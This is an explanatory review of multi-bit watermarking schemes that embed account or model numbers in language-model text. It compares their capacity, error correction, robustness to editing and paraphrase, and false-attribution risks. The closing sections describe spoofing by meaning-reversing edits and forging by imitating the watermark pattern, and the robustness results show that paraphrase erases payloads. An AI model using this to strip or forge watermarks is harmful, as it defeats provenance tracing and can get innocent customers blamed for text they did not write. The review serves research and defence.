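# Multi-bit watermarks for tracing generated text to users and models

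## How can generated text carry a user or model number?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but someone with a secret key can test for it. With a zero-bit watermark, the simplest kind, the key holder can learn only whether a text probably came from a particular model. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, called the payload, such as an account number, a model version or the time of generation, which the key holder can read from the text alone. In 2023, three research groups published different ways to put a payload into the output of large language models, and many later schemes build on them. All three extended the same zero-bit method, the green-list watermark.

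### Tokens and the green list

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Token k, with score l_k, gets the probability exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After "The weather today is", the words "cold", "lovely" and "grey" may all be plausible, and few readers would care which one is chosen, so a watermark can use the choice to carry information.

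Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the following procedure for each new token:

1. Hash the preceding token with a secret key. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. Use that number to seed a random number generator, and let the generator choose a share γ of the vocabulary. This share is the green list for the current step.
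3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. Apply softmax and sample as usual.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and starts with a quarter of the probability. After the boost, it holds 7.4 / (7.4 + 3), or 71%, of the probability. A text of 200 tokens will then contain about 142 green ones, compared with about 50 if written by someone without the key. If the next token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing. This protects the quality of the text, but leaves very little watermark in predictable passages such as computer code or memorised quotations.

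Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at every step and counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens. In unmarked text g should average γT, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T), so the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which in theory happens to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. One of their sample outputs has 28 green tokens out of 36. With γ = 0.25, the number expected by chance is 9, and the probability of getting 28 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a trial on some 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them crossed the threshold.

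However, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran a million checks on unmarked text (100,000 Wikipedia passages under ten keys each) and found many more false positives than the z-test predicts. The test relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for short or repetitive texts. In a bulleted list, for instance, the same context keeps producing the same green list, so one chance match is counted repeatedly. When they used an exact binomial test and scored each combination of context and token only once, the measured rates agreed with the theory in nearly all settings.

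### How long a payload must be

If a company finds its model's output in a propaganda campaign, a zero-bit watermark can show that the model wrote the posts, but not who requested them. In *Advancing Beyond Identification*, Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) want the company to be able to find the account, ban it and, if necessary, go to the police. A payload in the text would allow this without logging everybody's queries, which they consider too expensive and too intrusive. In the process they describe, the provider embeds a payload in its response to a user's prompt, and the user publishes the text, perhaps after editing it. If the text turns out to be harmful, the provider tests it for the watermark and then decodes the payload. The decoder therefore has to work on altered text and without the prompt. In *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs*, Wang, Yang and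 colleagues (2023) mention other uses, such as recording model versions and generation times or helping users prove that a text is theirs.

A payload of b bits can take 2^b values. Ten bits are plenty for numbering the versions of a model. Thirty bits can number 1.07 billion accounts, and 32 bits can number 4.3 billion. Yoo and colleagues reach a similar size by encoding a username. The POSIX standard for operating systems allows 65 different characters in a username, so each character takes 7 bits and a five-character name takes 35. There are only about 1.16 billion such names, so 31 bits would be enough if the provider numbered them instead. A large service needs about 30 bits to identify one customer, and a date covering eleven years would add another 12.

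### Hashing the message into the seed

The codable watermarking of Wang and colleagues changes the first step of the green-list procedure. In the plain version, Vanilla-Marking, the generator hashes the payload together with the preceding token. Each payload therefore has its own split of the vocabulary after every token, unrelated to the splits of the others, and the generator boosts the tokens on the green list for the current account's payload. To decode the text, the key holder rebuilds the lists that each possible payload would have produced, scores how well the text fits them, and reports the payload with the best fit.

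A random half of the vocabulary may contain none of the words that fit. If only three words make sense at some point, there is a one in eight chance that all three fall outside the boosted half, and the boost may then favor a worse word. Balance-Marking, the more elaborate version, uses a second, smaller language model to prevent this. The encoder shuffles the vocabulary with the seed and goes down the shuffled list, adding up the probabilities that the second model assigns, until the sum reaches at least one half. It boosts the tokens counted so far, which nearly always include a reasonably likely word. Where one word is almost certain, the sum cannot reach one half without it, so that word is boosted for every payload and the decoder in effect skips that point.

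The second model in their main experiments was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It received only the last ten tokens, not the prompt, because the decoder must be able to repeat its calculations later. Using a second model slows encoding, which took 9.5 seconds with GPT-2 and 16.4 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. The second model must also split text into the same tokens as the model generating the text, so Yoo and colleagues, who worked with LLaMA models, could only compare their own method with the plain version.

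### Shifting the vocabulary by the message

Fernandez and colleagues use an even simpler method, which gives every payload its own secret key, runs the ordinary detector with each key in turn, and picks the payload whose key gives the lowest p-value. Implemented directly, this would require a new set of random numbers for every payload at every token. They avoid this with a cyclic shift. The generator draws a single string of random marks, and payload m uses that string shifted by m places, so token number v gets the mark at place v + m. Because the marks are random, shifting them by even one place gives a green list as unrelated to the old one as a new draw would.

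The shift also speeds up decoding. For each token in the text, the decoder shifts the string of marks by that token's number and adds the result to a running total with one entry per payload. After the last token, it picks the payload with the best score. With many candidates, some payload may fit well by luck, so the winner's p-value must be corrected from p to 1 − (1 − p)^M, where M is the number of payloads. Among 100,000 accounts, a match with a p-value of 3 in 100,000, which would be convincing in a single test, turns up by luck 95% of the time.

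### What the search costs

Cyclic shift and codable watermarking must both compare all 2^b possible payloads to extract b bits, so each additional bit doubles the work. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, cite about 8 hours to extract 32 bits from one short text with cyclic shift, and 2.3 hours with codable watermarking. At 40 bits, these times would grow to about 85 days and 25 days. Wang and colleagues used 20-bit messages. For longer payloads, they suggest cutting the text into segments that each carry a separate message, but the full payload then can't be recovered correctly if any segment fails.

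Cyclic shift also slows text generation for every customer, including those whose text is never traced. The string of marks needs at least as many positions as there are possible payloads, so a string only as long as the vocabulary limits the payload to about 15 bits. Yoo and colleagues found that generating a sample took 14 seconds with a 16-bit payload and 50 seconds with a 24-bit one.

In return, the search makes full use of every token. With 200 tokens, a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary and δ = 2, under the same idealised conditions as before, the true payload scores about 142. A wrong payload typically scores about 50, give or take 6. The highest-scoring of the 255 wrong payloads at 8 bits will reach the high sixties, and the highest-scoring of four billion at 32 bits will reach about 90, still far below the true payload's score.

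Suppose heavy editing lowers the true score to 80. At 8 bits the right account still has the highest score. At 32 bits a wrong account does, and its number is unrelated to the right one. Yoo and colleagues call this all-or-nothing behaviour. The lists for 0001 are no closer to those for 0000 than the lists for 1111 are, so a wrong answer is a random number with about half its bits correct by chance. *MirrorMark* (2026), which presents a later multi-bit scheme, makes a related criticism of cyclic shift. It describes decoding as a choice among many symmetrical hypotheses, which the shifts alone do not separate as far as they could, so reliability falls as the number of messages grows.

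A nearly correct account number is hardly better than a random one on its own, because even one wrong bit points to somebody else. It becomes useful if the provider has added an error-correcting code, which is redundancy that lets the decoder repair a few misread parts. This works only if misreading one part doesn't cause the decoder to misread others.

### One position per token

Yoo and colleagues get this separation by giving each token only one part of the payload to carry. They call the idea position allocation and the method MPAC. *XMark* (2026), a more recent scheme, treats it as the classic solution. The steps for each token are:

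1. Hash the preceding token into a seed, as in the green-list watermark.
2. Use the seed to pick one position in the payload.
3. Look up the digit at that position.
4. Shuffle the vocabulary with the seed and cut it into r equal lists.
5. Add δ to the scores in the list whose number is that digit, then sample.

With two lists, each digit is one bit. The default, γ = 0.25, allows four lists, so each digit has four possible values, or two bits. The decoder goes through the text only once, however many payloads are possible. For each token, it works out which position the token encodes and which list it came from, then adds a vote to a table. The list with the most votes at a position gives the digit.

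Take account number 180 as an 8-bit payload. In binary it is 10110100, and in pairs of bits 10, 11, 01, 00, or the digits 2, 3, 1, 0. There are four positions, so a text of 200 tokens provides about 50 tokens for each. If the four lists start out equally probable at every step, a boost of δ = 2 raises the right list to 71% and leaves just under 10% for each of the others. The expected votes, rounded, are:

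| Position | Digit | List 0 | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | **36** | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **36** |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | **36** | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | **36** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An editor would have to replace many words to overturn a vote of 36 against 5. With 32 bits, the same 200 tokens are split among 16 positions, 12 or 13 each, and the expected vote falls to about 9 against 1. The odds per token are the same, but changing a few tokens can now make a digit wrong. A wrong digit doesn't affect the other fifteen, which makes error correction practical.

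Real texts do worse than this calculation predicts. The lists rarely start out equally likely, and a predictable token counts toward whichever list it happens to be in. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) points out that the positions also fill unevenly. If 200 tokens are each assigned at random to one of 16 positions, the emptiest position will typically get only six or seven.

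MPAC is fast at both generating and decoding text. Yoo and colleagues measured about 8 seconds to generate 250 tokens and about a tenth of a second to decode them, with hardly any difference between 8 and 32 bits. In *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) count one pass over the text for MPAC and 2^b for the two search methods. They argue that MPAC harms text quality because boosting only a quarter of the vocabulary leaves fewer suitable words than boosting half. A larger list would harm quality less, but with δ unchanged it would also weaken the signal. Payload length does not affect quality, because each token gets the same size of list and the same boost whether there are four positions or sixteen.

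The table of votes also shows which digits are doubtful. Where the leading list is only just ahead, the decoder can try the runner-up too and return a short list of candidate payloads instead of a single one. The decoder can also use the table to test whether the text has a watermark, by adding up the winning votes from every position and putting the total into the z formula as g. Unmarked text can score high on this test, because the decoder always picks the list with the most votes out of four, and even in unmarked text that list gets more votes than average. With 16 positions and 200 tokens, unmarked text should give about 79 winning votes instead of 50. That is a z of nearly 5, enough to cross the threshold of 4 used for the plain green list. Yoo and colleagues found that the scores of marked and unmarked texts move closer together as the payload grows, so a provider has to set a new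 threshold for each payload length.

Position allocation also works with other ways of marking a token. The MPAC paper sketches a hybrid in which each position holds a block of several bits, written by cyclic shift, so the decoder searches only within a block. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the green list with a tournament, in which candidate tokens are paired and a secret scoring function determines which token in each pair advances. The bit at the chosen position determines whether the tournament uses one set of scores or its opposite.

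Gloaguen and colleagues say that most multi-bit schemes still allocate tokens to positions in the payload, and they propose one that doesn't. Their encoder splits the vocabulary at random once for each bit of the payload, then favours tokens whose sides match the payload's bits in as many splits as possible. To decode, the key holder looks up each token's side in every split and takes a majority vote for each bit. All 200 tokens therefore vote on all 32 bits, and the key holder doesn't have to search through four billion payloads. Each vote is weaker than in MPAC, because an average token matches 16 of the 32 bits by chance and the encoder can choose only among the few plausible tokens that match somewhat more.

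## How many bits fit in a passage, and how many survive editing?

Predictable passages hold little payload, just as they hold little of a zero-bit watermark, because few next words are likely. With δ = 2, a favoured list that starts with 50% of the probability rises to 88%, but one that starts with 1% rises to only about 7%. In the second case, the next word comes from outside the list about 93% of the time, and the decoder counts a vote for the wrong digit.

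Entropy measures this freedom of choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of one bit, while a choice between words with probabilities of 99% and 1% has 0.08 bits. When Yoo and colleagues had a chat model answer questions, it usually began by restating the question, which left little room for a payload, and accuracy dropped. Gloaguen and colleagues varied the entropy directly by changing the temperature, a setting that makes the model's word probabilities more even as it rises. With answers of 250 to 350 tokens, the MC2Mark scheme recovered none of its 32-bit payloads at a temperature of 0.7 and 20.9% of them at a temperature of 1.

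A provider can also fit more bits into the text with a larger boost. Janas and colleagues use δ = 6, which raises a list's share of the probability from 1% to 80%. But a larger boost makes the model write words it would otherwise have been unlikely to choose. Yoo and colleagues measured this effect with perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text less probable. Raising δ from 2 to 5 increased their bit accuracy from 94.7% to 99.5% with 8-bit payloads, and the perplexity from 5.6 to 13.7.

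### The limit without distortion

In *ArcMark*, Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026) work out how many bits a passage can carry without the text getting worse. They consider distortion-free watermarks, which leave the model's token probabilities unchanged when averaged over the secret key. Suppose "cold" and "grey" each have a probability of one half. The key labels every word in the vocabulary 0 or 1 at random, and the encoder picks whichever of the two words has a label that matches the bit being sent. Across many keys, each word still appears half the time.

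Choosing between two words by their labels doesn't transmit a full bit, because half the time both words have the same label and the encoder can't change which label is sent. The decoder can't detect these cases because it receives only the chosen word. It reads the right label 75% of the time, which gives about 0.19 bits per token.

Gilani and colleagues define capacity as the highest number of payload bits per token at which the probability of a wrong payload can be made as small as one likes in a long enough text, without distortion. Their theorem gives it as

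R = max I(W; X),

where X is the token, W is what the encoder computes from the payload and the key, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one of them reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing W, and of choosing a token from W and the model's current probabilities, that leave those probabilities intact on average. The encoder learns the probabilities one step at a time, and the decoder never learns them.

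In one artificial case, every step offers two equally likely words drawn at random from a large vocabulary. The capacity is then 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.2787 bits per token, although the entropy is one bit per token. At that rate, 200 tokens could hold about 56 bits, and a 32-bit account number would need at least 115 tokens. Real text offers two equally likely words at some steps, but no real choice or dozens of options at others, so 0.2787 is not an upper limit for it. The theorem also treats the probabilities at successive steps as independent, and the calculation assumes that nobody edits the text.

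ArcMark reaches the limit in the two-word case. It arranges the vocabulary in a secret order around a circle, turns the payload and the key into a point on the circle, and picks a token near that point as often as the model's probabilities allow. Every token depends on the whole payload, so the decoder has to try every payload, as it does with cyclic shift.

### Correct bits and correct payloads

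Papers report accuracy in two ways. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits decoded correctly, and random guessing scores 50%. The match rate is the share of texts whose whole payload is decoded correctly, and it is the measure that matters for finding an account. If each bit is correct with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, the probability of decoding a whole 32-bit payload correctly is 0.95³², or 19%. A match rate of 90% would require a bit accuracy of 99.7%.

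Yoo and colleagues mainly reported bit accuracy for MPAC, the position-allocation method. They generated news-like passages of 250 tokens with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and correctly decoded 98.6% of the bits in 8-bit payloads, 95.1% at 16 bits, 90.0% at 24 and 87.1% at 32. Larger payloads also made the watermark harder to detect. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of human texts, the share of marked texts detected fell from 98% with no payload to 91% with 32 bits (an appendix gives 99.7% and 91.5%). MPAC's match rates are lower than its bit accuracy. Janas and colleagues reported about 74% for 16 bits and 30% for 24 in short texts.

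Bit accuracy and full-payload recovery can rank schemes in opposite orders. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several distortion-free schemes with 16-bit payloads. BiMark, a 2025 scheme that gives each token one payload bit, recovered 84.8% of the bits but only 11.4% of the full payloads. ArcMark recovered 70.7% of the bits and 41.7% of the full payloads. ArcMark is all-or-nothing, like cyclic shift, so its errors are concentrated in some of the texts, while BiMark gets a few bits wrong in most of them.

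### What error correction buys

An error-correcting code can repair a few wrong bits per text. For example, a 20-bit payload can be written as five symbols of 4 bits each. A Reed–Solomon code treats these symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at nine points, and the watermark embeds the nine results instead of the five symbols. Two different polynomials with five coefficients agree in at most four points, so any two valid sequences differ in at least five of their nine symbols. If the decoder misreads two symbols, the true sequence is still the closest valid one.

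With the code, nine symbols share the tokens that five shared before. In a passage of 200 tokens, each symbol gets about 22 votes instead of 40, so the decoder misreads it more often. Suppose the error rate per symbol doubles from 5% to 10%. Without the code, all five symbols are right 77% of the time. With it, the message is recovered if at most two of the nine symbols are wrong, which happens 95% of the time. But the code can hurt when the signal is badly damaged. If editing has already pushed the error rates to 20% without the code and 40% with it, the message is recovered 33% of the time without the code and 23% with it.

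In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) assigned tokens to segments of the payload and encoded the payload with Reed–Solomon codes. With 20 bits in 200 tokens, they recovered the full payload from 97.6% of texts, compared with 49.2% for MPAC. They also proved that, in the same setting, the payload survives an average edit distance (insertions, deletions and replacements) of 17 per paragraph, or about one token in twelve. A paraphrase normally changes far more than that, so the bound does not cover it.

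Janas and colleagues add more redundancy by encoding a 24-bit payload as 127 bits, one for each token. Any two of their codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the decoder can tolerate 17 wrong bits. Recovery is nearly perfect for 16 to 24 bits in 200 tokens, and still strong in 127 tokens for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. It is weaker for some instruction-tuned models, whose word choices are more predictable. Each bit is tied to a token's position, so deleting one word shifts all the bits after it. They therefore recommend a decoder that compares sequences by edit distance, which helps with deletions and light paraphrasing but much less with insertions and heavier rewriting.

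### Using the vote margins

A simple decoder takes the majority vote at each position and passes the resulting bits to the error-correcting code. This treats a vote of 100 to 99 like a vote of 100 to 0. A soft decoder keeps the margins. Suppose the encoder sends one bit three times, and the votes for 1 and 0 are 20 to 2, 10 to 11 and 10 to 12. The simple decoder chooses 0, which wins two of the three positions. The soft decoder adds the margins of +18, −1 and −2 to get +15, so it chooses 1.

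Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVEMARK*, apply this to longer codes by choosing the valid codeword that best agrees with all the margins together. Each codeword is twice as long as the payload it encodes. They split the payload into blocks of at most 16 bits, so a longer payload adds blocks instead of making the search exponentially longer.

The rest of the scheme builds on BiMark, which adjusts the probabilities of each token in ten successive layers. Each layer splits the vocabulary in two, then raises the probability of one half and lowers that of the other. A secret coin toss, combined with the payload bit, determines which half goes up, so the changes cancel out over many keys. BiMark uses all ten layers of a token for the same bit. WeaveMark divides them among several bits, so that no bit is left with too few tokens. It also shuffles the layers, because the early ones are more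 reliable. Votes from the first layer were right 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the tenth.

Park and colleagues added these changes one at a time, with 32-bit payloads in 200 tokens:

| Version | Bit accuracy before correction | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| BiMark | 93.2% | 20.8% |
| + several bits per token | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| + shuffled layers | 96.7% | 55.9% |
| + soft-decoded code (WeaveMark) | 90.5% | 89.8% |
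| BiMark with the same code | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Adding the code raises the match rate by 34 points, even though it lowers bit accuracy by six because twice as many bits share the same tokens. The last row shows that BiMark trails by nine points when it uses the same code, so most of the headline gap (89.8% against 20.8%) comes from giving one scheme a code and the other none.

All these match rates come from texts known to contain a payload. A provider must first check whether a text contains one. When Park and colleagues reserved two of the ten layers for this check, the match rate for 32 bits fell to 71.2%. Longer texts also improve recovery. In a second set of tests, with Mistral-7B, WeaveMark recovered 48.0% of 32-bit payloads from 100 tokens, 76.3% from 150 and 89.4% from 200. It needed 500 tokens to reach a similar rate for 64 bits.

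### Changing individual words

Replacing a word damages more than one vote because it also gives the decoder the wrong seed for the next token or tokens. If the seed depends on two preceding tokens, one substitution affects three votes. Using fewer preceding tokens limits the damage, but it leaves more tokens unmarked in distortion-free schemes, which must skip any token whose context has occurred before. WeaveMark marked 86.6% of tokens with two preceding tokens and 97.2% with four. The shorter context was still the better choice because, after synonyms replaced 20% of the tokens, the match rate for 16 bits was 40.7% with two preceding tokens and 9.9% with four.

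Park and colleagues' main test used LLaMA-3-8B with 16-bit payloads in 200 tokens. After they replaced 10% of the tokens with synonyms, WeaveMark recovered 86.0% of the payloads and BiMark recovered 30.7%. After 20% substitution, WeaveMark recovered 44.2% and BiMark 6.6%. With 32-bit payloads, which are long enough for a large service, WeaveMark recovered 32.1% after 10% substitution, 2.7% after 20%, and none after 30%.

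At 30% substitution, Qu and colleagues' scheme outperformed WeaveMark, recovering 9.6% of 16-bit payloads compared with 7.1%. Qu's scheme used a boost of δ = 3, which visibly lowered text quality, and a context of only one token. In the Mistral tests, insertions and deletions did less harm than substitutions. After 20% of the tokens were randomly deleted, WeaveMark recovered 73.0% of 16-bit payloads, and the best of five other schemes recovered 15.5%.

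### Paraphrase

Paraphrasing changes both the words and their contexts. Yoo and colleagues found it so much harder to withstand than mixing in human text that they tested only 8-bit payloads against it. After GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat model at the time, rewrote the text, MPAC's bit accuracy was 73.3% for 250-token passages and 79.5% for 500-token passages.

They also report bit accuracy of about 90% or more when the decoder may return 16 candidates, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Eight bits allow only 256 payloads, and 16 picked at random, without looking at the text, would on average include one with about 80% of its bits right. The score counts only the candidate closest to the true payload, so it doesn't measure how often the true payload is on the list. Returning several candidates is more useful for long payloads. At 32 bits, where 16 candidates are a negligible share of the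 four billion possible payloads, it raised bit accuracy on unedited text from 87.1% to 92.7%.

How many bits survive paraphrasing depends heavily on how much the paraphraser changes. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, has separate settings from 0 to 100 for changes in vocabulary and in word order. With vocabulary at 20 and the order unchanged, Yoo and colleagues still decoded 92.2% of the bits of 8-bit payloads. With both settings at 60, they decoded 71.9%, about the same as after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5. Park and colleagues used DIPPER only at mild settings. With both at 20, WeaveMark recovered 49.0% of 16-bit payloads, Qu's scheme 22.9% and BiMark 9.8%. After translation into French and back, WeaveMark recovered 36.6%, and no other scheme recovered more than 4.0%.

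Gilani and colleagues also translated text into French and back, with a 30% chance of translation for each sentence. With 24-bit payloads, ArcMark recovered more payloads from this partly translated text than BiMark did from unedited text, on all three models they tested.

Gloaguen and colleagues report the most sobering results. They compared their scheme, which writes every bit into every token, with eight earlier schemes on unedited text. On edited text, they compared it with the six of those that can handle 32 bits. Llama 3.1-8B answered questions in 250 to 350 tokens, with settings that barely affected text quality. Deleting 10% of the words reduced every scheme's match rate to almost zero, while bit accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 70.7%, with their own scheme highest. After GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased the text, bit accuracy for all seven schemes was between 49.8% and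 50.9%, about what guessing would give.

Even with stronger watermarks, few whole payloads survived editing. When Gloaguen and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise as high as 12, from 3.15 without a watermark, their scheme decoded 89.8% of the bits after 20% synonym substitution, but no scheme recovered more than 6.8% of whole payloads after any of the edits. After paraphrase, bit accuracy never exceeded 52.4%. They suggest computing the seed from the meaning of the context instead of its exact words. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead use language models trained as paraphrasers to write the payload into a text. They report that the watermark withstands word substitution and sentence-level paraphrase.

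The main paraphrase results differ in almost every condition:

| Tested by | Model and length | Payload | Rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, 500 tokens | 8 bits | GPT-3.5 | 79.5% of bits |
| Park and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B, 200 tokens | 16 bits | DIPPER, both settings at 20 | 49.0% of payloads |
| Park and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 200 tokens | 16 bits | into French and back | 36.6% of payloads |
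| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B, 250–350 tokens | 32 bits | GPT-5-mini | 50.9% of bits at best |

WeaveMark was tested against a milder paraphraser than the binomial scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues was, and with a payload half as long, so this table doesn't establish that only WeaveMark survives paraphrase. WeaveMark also appeared too late to be included in the tests in which GPT-5-mini rewrote the text. None of these tests shows a payload of about 30 bits, enough to give every account on a large service its own number, surviving a thorough rewrite by a current chat model.

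A scheme's results on unedited text can differ widely from one paper to another. BiMark recovered 83.0% of 16-bit payloads from 200 tokens in the main test by Park and colleagues, but 11.4% from longer texts in the test by Gloaguen and colleagues. Park's test had a model continue news articles at a temperature of 1, while Gloaguen's had an instruction-tuned model answer questions at 0.7, which leaves much less freedom in word choice. Researchers also choose the strength at which they run competing schemes, and sometimes have to reimplement them. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote their own versions of four of the eight earlier schemes, including ArcMark, because no official code existed. Qu's scheme recovered 97.6% of 20-bit payloads in its own paper, but between 65% and 84% of 16-bit payloads in the tests by Park and colleagues.

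## Can a text be traced to the wrong account?

Heavy editing can make a payload unreadable, but many decoders still return a number, which may by chance belong to a customer who had nothing to do with the text. Someone can also produce a wrong number deliberately, by forging a payload or mixing the outputs of several accounts.

### Chance matches

Suppose a provider tests a text against every account, and unmarked text has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular account. With ten million accounts, an unmarked text has about a 1% chance of matching at least one. To limit false matches to one in a million unmarked texts, the provider must require a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for each account. The stricter threshold makes little difference for unedited text. With 200 tokens and a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, a text needs 90 green tokens to reach one in a billion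 and 99 to reach 10⁻¹³, while a marked text under ideal conditions has about 142. If editing lowers the count to 95, the text passes the first threshold but not the second.

Such tiny p-values can be trusted only if the test is right. Fernandez and colleagues report an unmarked passage about a genus of insects that got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it repeated the same tokens. Their corrected scoring fixes this, but a million checks can't confirm a false-positive rate much below one in a million, so a rate like 10⁻¹³ is a theoretical estimate.

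Position-allocation decoders read the payload digit by digit without comparing the text with a list of customers, and they get an arbitrary number from unmarked text. If ten million accounts use the 16.8 million numbers that 24 bits allow, a random decoding points to a real customer about 60% of the time. With 48 bits, the same accounts take up only one number in 28 million. If the provider also assigns those numbers at random, a payload with one wrong bit will almost certainly match no account. However, 48 bits need roughly twice as much text as 24 to give each position the same number of votes.

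A provider can also check whether a text is watermarked before it reads the payload. Cyclic shift and MPAC use the same tokens for detection and for the payload, so unmarked text scores higher as the number of possible payloads grows. Fu and Russell (2025) show in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* that a provider gaining customers must therefore accept more false positives to keep its miss rate constant. Their Dual Watermark uses a hash of the preceding tokens to reserve some tokens for detection and the rest for the account number. All accounts share one detection key, so adding accounts no longer raises the false-positive rate, but fewer tokens remain for the payload. A watermarked text that has been edited can still pass the detection test and then decode to the wrong account.

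Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when marked texts are rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, a 2026 review of deployment problems, gives the example of a platform that scans a million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. According to the review, an internal flag and a legal attribution need different standards of evidence.

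### Accepting only the expected payload

Error correction can add to the problem, because a decoder that accepts the nearest valid codeword will sometimes find one in unmarked text. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) controls these false matches by fixing the codeword for each block of text in advance and rejecting all others.

In their default setting, a block has 63 tokens, each carrying one bit, and the 63 bits encode seven bits of payload. The ordinary decoder for this code can repair up to 15 wrong bits. If unmarked text behaves like random bits, the probability that a block comes within 15 bits of the expected codeword is

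p = Σ C(63, i) / 2⁶³ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to 15. The decoder also tries 21 alignments per block, in case insertions or deletions have shifted the tokens. A text of 500 tokens has seven full blocks, and one match is enough to flag it, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.28%. If the decoder accepted any of the 128 valid codewords, the same bound would be 35%. CORE-BREW adds a soft decoder that can accept blocks with more than 15 errors. This changes the bound, so Kim and colleagues analyse it separately and also measure false positives directly.

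The tests used 500-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. CORE-BREW detected 93.8% of unedited marked texts in one dataset and 98.2% in the other, and flagged no unmarked text. MPAC and Qu's scheme detected nearly all marked texts but also flagged a large share of unmarked ones, more than 90% in some tests. The comparison used each method's default or recommended threshold. Stricter thresholds would presumably have reduced those false positives but also detected fewer marked texts.

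Editing lowered CORE-BREW's detection rates while false positives stayed below 1%:

| Change to the text | Detected, first dataset | Detected, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| 10% of tokens replaced by synonyms | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| 10% insertions | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrase by a T5 model | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 56.7% | 59.8% |

These figures don't measure how often CORE-BREW would find the right customer, because its decoder must be given the codeword to check for. It can confirm a suspected payload but can't read an unknown one. To search for an account, the provider would have to repeat the check for every candidate, and the chance of a false match would again grow with the number of accounts. One matching block also isn't enough to identify an account, since it fixes only seven bits, which about 78,000 of ten million accounts would share.

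### Changing what a genuine text says

Spoofing means making the detector credit a text to a model or user that did not produce it. The simplest kind, piggyback spoofing, changes a few words of a watermarked text to change its meaning, which requires no knowledge of the key. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's tribute to an award winner becomes an attack on the same person. "Problem-solver" turns into "troublemaker", and "outstanding character" into "questionable character". The share of green words falls only from 95% to 85%, so the detector still reports a watermark with high confidence.

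If the tribute had carried a payload, the altered version would probably still contain the number of the account that generated the original. So when a customer publishes model-written text, strangers can turn it into something harmful that traces back to the customer.

The better a watermark withstands edits, the easier it is to change what a text says and still have it traced to the original account. A decoder that uses only the lists the words came from can't distinguish a synonym from an antonym. WeaveMark still recovered most 16-bit payloads after synonyms replaced a tenth of the tokens, and it would probably do about as well if the new words reversed the meaning.

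An and colleagues try to distinguish paraphrases from malicious edits by deriving the green list from the meaning of the whole text. They train a model to produce nearly the same list for a paraphrase, but a different list when somebody reverses the sentiment or inserts abuse. A malicious edit should then destroy the watermark. Earlier meaning-based schemes relied on general-purpose sentence models, which, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), often miss a large change in meaning caused by a small change in wording. An and colleagues' method starts from a finished text, which a language model paraphrases while adding the watermark. It is a zero-bit scheme, so it protects the reputation of the model's provider but doesn't identify customers.

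### Imitating the watermark in new text

A forger can also study many genuine outputs, learn which words the watermark tends to favour, and produce new text with the same pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested one such method on green-list watermarks. The detector accepted 98–100% of the forged texts, even though many failed to meet an automatic standard of text quality. Only 47–64% passed both tests.

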